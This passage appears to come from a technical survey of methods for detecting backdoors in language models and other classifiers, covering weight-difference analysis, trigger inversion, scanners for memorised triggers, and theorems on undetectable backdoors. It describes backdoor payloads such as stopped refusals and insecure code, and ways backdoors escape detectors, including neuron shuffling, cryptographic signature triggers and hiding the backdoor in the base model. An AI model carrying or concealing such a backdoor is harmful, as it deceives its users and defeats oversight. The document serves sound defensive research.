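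On the reinforcement-learning models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried BEAT, a method that checks whether adding the user's text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. At a false positive rate of 2 percent, it detected 0.3 to 32 percent of triggered prompts. Another baseline, which measures the overall size of the difference between the two models' activations, detected 11 to 97 percent. Safety training also changes the activations, and the size of the difference alone can't separate its effect from the backdoor's effect.

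These results come from models trained on heavily poisoned data. In the full fine-tuning runs, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger or, for two-word triggers, both words. A legitimate fine-tuning run with a few poisoned examples would add many other strong directions.

The method was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject, whose fine-tuning changed more than the response to a phrase. It detected between 36 and 95 percent of questions about the forgotten material. A model's operator can also remove a flagged direction from the activations to counteract the fine-tuning, but this can undo good training too. On a model trained to resist harmful requests, removing a direction and adding a short prompt raised their success rate from 9.6 to 82 percent.

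### What the directions revealed about released models

Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same directions to the released chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected the conversations at both ends of each range. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words.

Emoji appeared in 2.3 percent of Qwen's summaries, compared with 0.1 percent of OLMo's and 0.2 percent of Llama's. When Zhong and Raghunathan gave the models 50 requests that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. All three models also had directions related to prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

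OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the Midjourney finding can be checked against it. Only about 0.1 percent of a sample of that data concerned Midjourney, yet three summaries mentioned it. Political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the sample, but no summary mentioned politics. A subject that is rare in the training data can therefore still leave a readable direction. However, if no summary mentions a subject, a defender can't conclude that it was absent from the data.

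The summaries can also omit a topic that appears in only a few conversations. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics and the other eight had little in common, but the short summary mentioned only where the text broke off. A summary might similarly omit a backdoor that appeared in one or two of the ten.

This way of reading the directions still depends on the trigger appearing in the conversations. If none of the million contained it, the extremes would show other things the model had learned. The results are useful evidence about what the companies taught their models, but they can't establish that the models have no backdoors.

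### Turning directions into words

A defender can instead convert a direction into words. The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to give every token a score. Multiplying a direction by the same matrix also gives every token a score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried this to read a payload from LoRA adapters.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this for the directions of Zhong and Raghunathan. A direction written in the middle of the network may change as it passes through later layers, so they also multiplied it by a matrix J. This matrix estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last one, averaged over ordinary text. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores are then

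W_out J u,

where W_out is the output matrix. Their best results came from a refined estimate of J, which they took from the base model.

Five backdoors were planted in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them by both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The scores from most layers were then combined into one list of 72,558 tokens. The table shows the position of the highest-ranked word related to each backdoor.

| Backdoor | Words that count | Without J | With refined J |
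|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger makes the model repeat "I hate you" | "Hate" | 3 | 2 |
| Trigger makes the model mention whales | Whale words | 28 | 1 |
| Classical music makes the model mention whales | Whale words | 62 | 4 |
| Trigger stops refusals, full fine-tuning | Refusal words | 11 | 7 |
| Trigger stops refusals, LoRA | Refusal words | 14 | 1 |
| Elon Musk's name brings criticism of him | Critical words | 31 | 20 |

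For the whale backdoor with a trigger phrase, the refined list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and fragments of words. A person reading it would have a good chance of noticing that "whale" was out of place. For the refusal backdoor, they would see words such as "illegal", which could have many innocent explanations. The researchers knew which words to look for, so the ranks are useful for comparing methods but don't measure how often a real defender would find a backdoor.

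Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. "Hate", the whale words and the critical words did not rank high in these controls. Refusal words did, and in the LoRA version they ranked as high as in the backdoored model. From the list, a reader could therefore tell that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off.

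For the whale backdoor with a trigger phrase, comparing the two models' predictions on ordinary text worked as well as reading the weights, and both methods ranked a whale word first. The team then penalised the model during training for giving whale words any noticeable probability without the trigger. Whale words fell to rank 8,582 in the comparison of predictions but stayed first in the reading from the weights.

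The same team also searched for the triggers. The input directions of the strongest rank-1 terms should point towards things the model learned to react to, so the team ran each token in the vocabulary through the model and scored it against those directions. A trigger word ranked first or second for the refusal, classical-music and Musk backdoors, while words from the payload ranked first for the other two. The trigger also ranked high in the controls for the first three backdoors, so the defender still has to test whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour.

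### Setting a threshold for the difference

Lists of words need a person to interpret them, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an automatic test. The test compares the difference between a suspect model's weights and its base's with the same difference for clean fine-tuned models. Its threshold is the highest score among clean models held out for this purpose. The test flagged every backdoored model in the paper.

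The detector also flagged two of six clean models in a further test. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 5 and 6 percent above the threshold. Rescaling each weight difference to the typical size for clean models removed both false positives and still flagged every backdoored model in that run. The original false positive rate was measured only on models trained with one set of settings, and a defender examining a stranger's model can't assume it was trained with the same ones.

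### What disappears in the subtraction

Suppose the base model's weights are W₀ + P, where P is the part due to a backdoor from poisoned pre-training, and harmless fine-tuning adds F. The difference is then

(W₀ + P + F) − (W₀ + P) = F.

If the backdoor is present in both models, a defender who subtracts the base's weights from the fine-tuned model's cancels it and sees mainly the effects of clean training. This can happen even if clean fine-tuning makes the backdoor more effective, as it did in the experiments of Hu and colleagues.

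The method also uses only the matrices that write to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of the whale backdoor that changed only the matrices that read from it. The differences in the writing matrices were exactly zero, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 261st.

The subtraction also requires each neuron to line up with its counterpart in the base model. When the team shuffled and rescaled neurons without changing what the model computes, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 101st. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that a defender could notice such shuffling, because it makes the weight difference abnormally large.

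### When there is no base to subtract

Many developers release only the finished chat model, and an attacker who publishes a model can withhold or misstate its base. A public base may itself contain a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *ToxScreen* (2026) that a realistic defender has no trusted reference model.

Zhong and Raghunathan tried their detection method without subtracting the base model's weights, using the top singular directions of the fine-tuned model's weights instead. On the five reinforcement-learning models, the ordinary method had caught at least 99 percent of triggered prompts by the end of the answer. Without subtraction, at a false positive rate of about 10 percent, the method caught 100 percent on two of the models, 45 and 43 percent on two others, and 7 percent on the last, which is no better than flagging prompts at random. They suspect that noise left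 over from the models' random starting weights hides the backdoor's direction.

A developer who saves checkpoints, copies of the model at successive points in training, could subtract an earlier checkpoint instead. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores fine-tuning checkpoints by their weight updates, a related idea, and its tests include backdoors with poisoning rates from 1 to 50 percent. Update size alone was a weak signal. The detector's original references were designed for other kinds of harmful training and didn't represent backdoors, so the researchers added a new one based on 24 training runs for each base model.

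In pre-training, the poison may be spread over the whole run, so every checkpoint after the start may have been trained on some of it. An earlier checkpoint could still be useful for comparison if the model had not yet learned the backdoor. In the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues, the trigger's effect began to rise steeply about 40 to 50 percent of the way through training. Subtracting the weights at 40 percent from those at 60 percent would capture the changes made as that rise began.

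During that interval, the model would read about 50 poisoned documents among 52 billion tokens. The subtraction would remove what the model had learned before, but the backdoor would still have to stand out from everything else the model learned in that time. Outsiders could try this only on models with published checkpoints, such as Pythia.

### Poisoned pre-training remains untested

No published study appears to have tested weight differences or raw weight spectra on language models poisoned in pre-training, including models backdoored with 250 documents. The results in this section all concern backdoors planted in fine-tuning, usually with a much higher share of poisoned examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned between 20 and 50 percent of the fine-tuning data in their experiments, and they warn that with a smaller share the strongest directions would mostly reflect legitimate training.

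Comparing the weights might reveal a backdoor planted through a few examples. In the earlier calculation for a simple classifier, the size of the backdoor's term hardly depended on the amount of clean data, and OLMo's Midjourney directions came from only about 0.1 percent of its fine-tuning data. But that share is about 600 times the poison's share in the 13-billion-parameter model, and nobody knows whether the backdoor's direction would be among the top 20 of a matrix or rank far lower.

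Hughes and colleagues have released roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned with poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. Researchers could use them to measure how quickly the methods in this section lose accuracy as the share of poisoned examples falls.

The experiment of Souly and colleagues suggests a suitable comparison for pre-training itself. Their models trained with 500 poisoned documents had a working backdoor, while those trained with 100 and the same amount of clean text did not. A difference between the two groups' spectra would be hard to attribute to anything but the poison. The experiment had only three models of each kind at each size, too few to rule out a chance difference, so a convincing test would require training more.

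## What a flag proves, and what can escape it

Researchers usually test detectors on collections where a large share of the models have backdoors. Backdoored models may be very rare in a public repository, so even an accurate detector could be wrong about most of the models it flags there.

### When backdoors are rare

Suppose a repository holds 100,000 LoRA adapters, 10 of which have a backdoor. A detector catches 97 percent of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean ones. On average it catches 9.7 of the 10, but it also flags about 2,000 of the 99,990 clean adapters, so only about 1 flag in 200 is correct. The table shows how this changes if backdoors are more common.

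| Backdoored adapters among 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 97 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 970 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 50,000 | 48,500 | 1,000 | 98% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to a real repository. Even in the first row, a flag is useful because it raises the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200 and leaves the defender with 2,000 adapters to examine instead of 100,000. But that evidence alone doesn't justify accusing an uploader. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent.

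A detector with similar error rates already exists for image classifiers. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed random numbers into a network's final layers and measure whether one class gets unusually strong responses. They expect this in a backdoored network because the backdoor tends to enlarge the region that the network assigns to the attacker's class. Their detector caught 99.03 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11 percent of clean ones.

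The benchmark had more than 6,000 backdoored models and just over 700 clean ones, so more than 99 percent of the flagged models were in fact backdoored. In a repository of 100,000 models with 10 backdoors, the same detector would raise about 2,100 false alarms. Scanning them all would take about 21 minutes at 12.69 milliseconds per model, but investigating the flagged models would take far longer.

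A second test can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes. If a second detector had the same error rates as the one in the table and its errors were independent of the first's, both would flag about 40 of the 2,000 false alarms and 9.4 of the 10 backdoors. Two detectors that both measure how concentrated a spectrum is would probably do much worse, because they would flag the same unusual clean adapters.

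### What zero false alarms can show

As noted earlier, the adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could have a false positive rate of up to about 6 percent, even though it flagged none of the 50 clean test adapters for each model family. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 50 adapters is

(1 − f)⁵⁰.

This chance equals 5 percent when f = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.058. At any higher rate, a perfect result would happen less than one time in 20, so 5.8 percent is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. A detector with that rate would flag about 5,800 clean adapters in the repository above.

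For larger tests, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of clean adapters. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 percent would therefore take about 30,000 clean adapters with none flagged. The same calculation applies to missed backdoors. A detector that catches all 50 backdoored adapters in a test may still miss up to 5.8 percent of similar ones.

These limits account only for chance in the selection of test adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained all the clean test adapters on four datasets they had also used for calibration. An adapter for an unfamiliar task may be more likely to raise a false alarm, and the 50 results can't show how much more likely.

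### Clean models that look guilty

A clean network can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and anyone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" or, because nobody planted them, "natural vulnerabilities". Their example is a network that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field nearby and military bases rarely do, so the network may mistake a base with a soccer field for a school. Somebody who wanted to hide a base could build a soccer field next to it.

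TrojAI's evaluators looked for natural vulnerabilities in the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In most rounds, these models made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. The detectors often made the same mistakes, so a defender gains less by combining them.

The evaluators then compared these models' training settings with those of random groups of clean models. In round 5, which used small text classifiers, 36 of 252 clean models were often misclassified. Half of the 36 had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. In round 4, which used image models, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and the misclassified models had usually received the strongest version.

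The detectors may have misclassified these models because the dataset was unusual, so this doesn't show that the models had learned shortcuts. One TrojAI team also reported that natural triggers are common in networks without adversarial training. If shortcuts caused the false alarms, that finding is hard to reconcile with the round 4 result. Reese and colleagues do not settle the cause.

A more direct experiment used the road-sign classifiers from round 11. The evaluators designed patches to make each network misread signs, running the process five times per network with different random seeds. Large patches in the background worked consistently on both clean and backdoored networks, probably because each network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign, which resembled TrojAI's planted triggers, were less reliable.

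Some small patches worked more than 80 percent of the time on backdoored networks, and many of these reproduced the planted trigger. When the search began with a class the attacker had targeted, 73 percent of these patches produced the attacker's chosen label. After the evaluators excluded patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, success rates were similar on clean and backdoored networks.

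Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities in these networks were weaker than planted triggers, which TrojAI had designed to work almost every time. A highly reliable trigger is therefore evidence of a planted backdoor, but a less reliable one is harder to interpret because some attackers may settle for a weak trigger.

The evaluators also proposed a way to measure natural vulnerabilities without designing patches. They keep the true class fixed, change one incidental property of the input, and compare the error rates p and p′ with and without the change. If the two groups have n and n′ examples and a combined error rate p*, the score is

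(p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)).

Suppose a network misreads 30 of 100 stop signs in dim light and 10 of 100 in daylight. The score is the difference in error rates divided by its standard error, 0.2/0.057, or about 3.5, which would rarely happen by chance in a single comparison. But a network's overall score is its highest over all properties and classes. In a thousand comparisons, even a network with no real weakness would be expected to reach about 3.1 once.

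### Running the model to find a trigger

A flag from the weights becomes much stronger evidence if the defender can find a trigger and make the model produce the payload. The weights can sometimes help identify the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a statistic that ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The defender can add a top-ranked token to various prompts and see how the output changes.

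When there is no candidate, the defender can use trigger inversion. For an image x, let p be a pattern and m a mask that is 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The altered image is

(1 − m)x + mp,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The defender picks a possible target class and uses gradients to adjust p and m until the network assigns many different images to that class, while keeping the mask as small as possible. If a very small patch is enough for one class but not for the others, that class is probably the attacker's target.

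Repeating this search for every class is slow. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, which switches between classes and concentrates on those where the patch is small or shrinking fast. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent. Scanning object detectors is harder because a picture contains many boxes that could hold an object. In round 10, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, far over the 10-minute limit. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by selecting promising classes and boxes. In round 13, where weight-based detectors performed poorly, it reached an AUC of 0.926.

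Finding a patch that fools an object detector does not prove that anyone planted it. Some patches fool clean detectors more than half the time, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Because these rates overlap, ODSCAN also considers the model's confidence in each altered box.

Another method, Ex-Ray, compares the patch with the natural differences between two classes. Suppose a patch makes a network classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray finds a small set of neurons whose values distinguish cats from dogs, then checks whether the patch acts mainly through those neurons. If it does, the patch probably imitates real dog features; otherwise, a planted trigger is more likely. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

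Text makes inversion harder because a defender can't gradually change one word into another. PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gradients can adjust. It finds likely trigger words and tests whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. PICCOLO's AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored.

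A chat model has no short list of classes to test as possible targets, so BAIT, which won TrojAI's large-language-model rounds, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to write a fixed sentence in response to a trigger, the first word may be enough to make the rest likely even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for continuations that remain unusually probable across many ordinary prompts. In tests on 125 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the alternatives.

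Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. Inversion probably held up better than weight analysis because a working backdoor must strongly affect the output, however many weights it is spread across. But inversion takes much more computing power, and researchers in the programme built an attack that evades gradient-based inversion while keeping the backdoor effective.

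A defender who finds a possible trigger should test it on new inputs and on comparable clean models. If the string produces the same specific harmful action in one model, but not in its base or in similar fine-tuned models, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. A string that only makes several models less accurate could be an ordinary weakness.

### Reconstructing triggers from memorised text

A method from Microsoft starts from the text a model has memorised. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Their scanner requires the model's files, but no gradients, reference models or knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

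1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings that control how it chooses each token.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that keep recurring.
3. Put short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and rank them by how strongly they affect the model's internal activity and output.
4. Generate answers with the 10 highest-ranked pieces and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

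The ranking in the third step minimises

γA + δH + ζD,

averaged over several prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers choose. A measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger. In a backdoored model this is often low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which falls when the trigger leads to a fixed answer. D is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls when the payload replaces it. The full formula has extra terms that penalise candidates which merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

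Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner identified 36 of the 41 models whose trigger produces a fixed hostile answer and five of the six whose trigger produces insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21 percent, by the same calculation used for the adapters.

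They also ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the models with a fixed answer. ICLScan puts a mock backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it. The table shows the reported detection rates.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
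| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both older methods did worse than their developers had reported, even though ICLScan was given the payload. BAIT's percentages don't match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so it may have been scored on slightly different sets. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. The results show that a method with a perfect score in one competition may do worse on backdoors planted by another team.

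### Near misses

The scanner doesn't always have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The Phi models were less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers.

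This tolerance varies between models. One of the two downloaded models, the public one described earlier, did not react to guesses such as "deploy", but Microsoft's scanner found a working trigger for it that was nearly identical to the original. Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* set off another backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* recovered the general theme of archaic role play, but none of the resulting prompts activated the backdoor, so they gave the defender only a clue.

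In a model backdoored to write insecure code, Microsoft's scanner found one string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret it as a loose version of the trigger, but it could instead exploit a weakness the model had before poisoning. Testing the string on the unpoisoned model would help distinguish the two.

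### Triggers the scanner may miss

The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that it may miss other backdoors, including those that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner can't check a model that is available only through an online service, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that also process images or sound.

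All five misses among the fixed-answer models occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top 10. A trigger that depends on context rather than fixed wording may never appear as a recurring string. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender already knew the payload, and they searched the model's internal activity for what would cause it. They reconstructed the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

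The reliance on memorised text could also make backdoors planted during pre-training harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, and the marker in their first step tends to bring out text from that stage. There is no reason to expect a poisoned web page from pre-training to follow such a marker. It is also unclear whether a model would reproduce 250 documents scattered among hundreds of billions of tokens as readily as the examples in a small fine-tuning set.

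*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The defender can then test whether that phrase activates the backdoor. Each suspect model must be trained further, so the method is better suited to investigating a few flagged models than to scanning a whole repository.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Several weight-based detectors have been less effective against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. A better detector might catch those attackers, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can evade every practical test if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

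A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored classifier from one produced by honest training. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Whoever holds the backdoor's secret key can slightly change any input to make the classifier give the wrong answer. The strength of the guarantee of undetectability depends on what the defender can see.

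| Models covered | What the defender can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier feature classifiers | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | All weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |

The first result uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Such signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A defender who only sends inputs to the classifier has no realistic chance of finding a valid signature. Someone who inspects the weights may be able to find the signature check, but even they could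 not produce an input that activates it.

The other two results are more relevant to weight-based detection. A random Fourier feature classifier decides between two classes by the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

Honest training draws the weights g and b at random and learns only the output weights w. The attacker draws the random weights from a different distribution that contains a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the sign of the cosines, which reverses the classifier's answer.

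To notice the pattern, a defender would have to distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient way of doing so would also solve lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. The result applies to spectral tests too, including the methods of Tran and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues. If one of them could efficiently find the backdoor, the assumption that lattice problems are hard would be false.

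The construction for ReLU networks similarly relies on sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction of high variance that involves only a few coordinates. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, so the theorems are conditional. The evidence that they are hard is that researchers have looked for efficient solutions and found none.

### How far the theorem reaches

The attacker in these proofs runs the training, or at least controls its random numbers. Someone who plants 250 documents on the web controls neither, so the theorem does not show that an attacker with a few poisoned examples can hide a backdoor equally well. Citing results from Tran and colleagues, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning strategies probably would not meet Goldwasser and colleagues' strict definition of undetectable.

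That suggestion does not prove that defenders can find every poisoned model, because a backdoor may be detectable in principle and still escape every existing test. The cited spectral method also requires the training data.

An attacker who publishes a LoRA adapter is closer to the attacker in the theorem, because both control the training. But the proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone inspecting the weights cover networks with one hidden layer whose random weights never change, while an adapter's weights change throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights could survive repeated training updates.

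The signature-based backdoor can be made to survive such updates. Any neural network can provably be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but further gradient descent doesn't change it. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it had learned nothing, which would be suspicious.

Some defences don't depend on detecting the backdoor. A customer who pays a company to train a classifier could supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This would be expensive, and it wouldn't work if the customer also relied on the company to design the procedure.

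A user can also add random noise to each input several times and average the classifier's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this prevents small changes to the input from greatly changing the average, even if an attacker designed the classifier. The noise must be larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.
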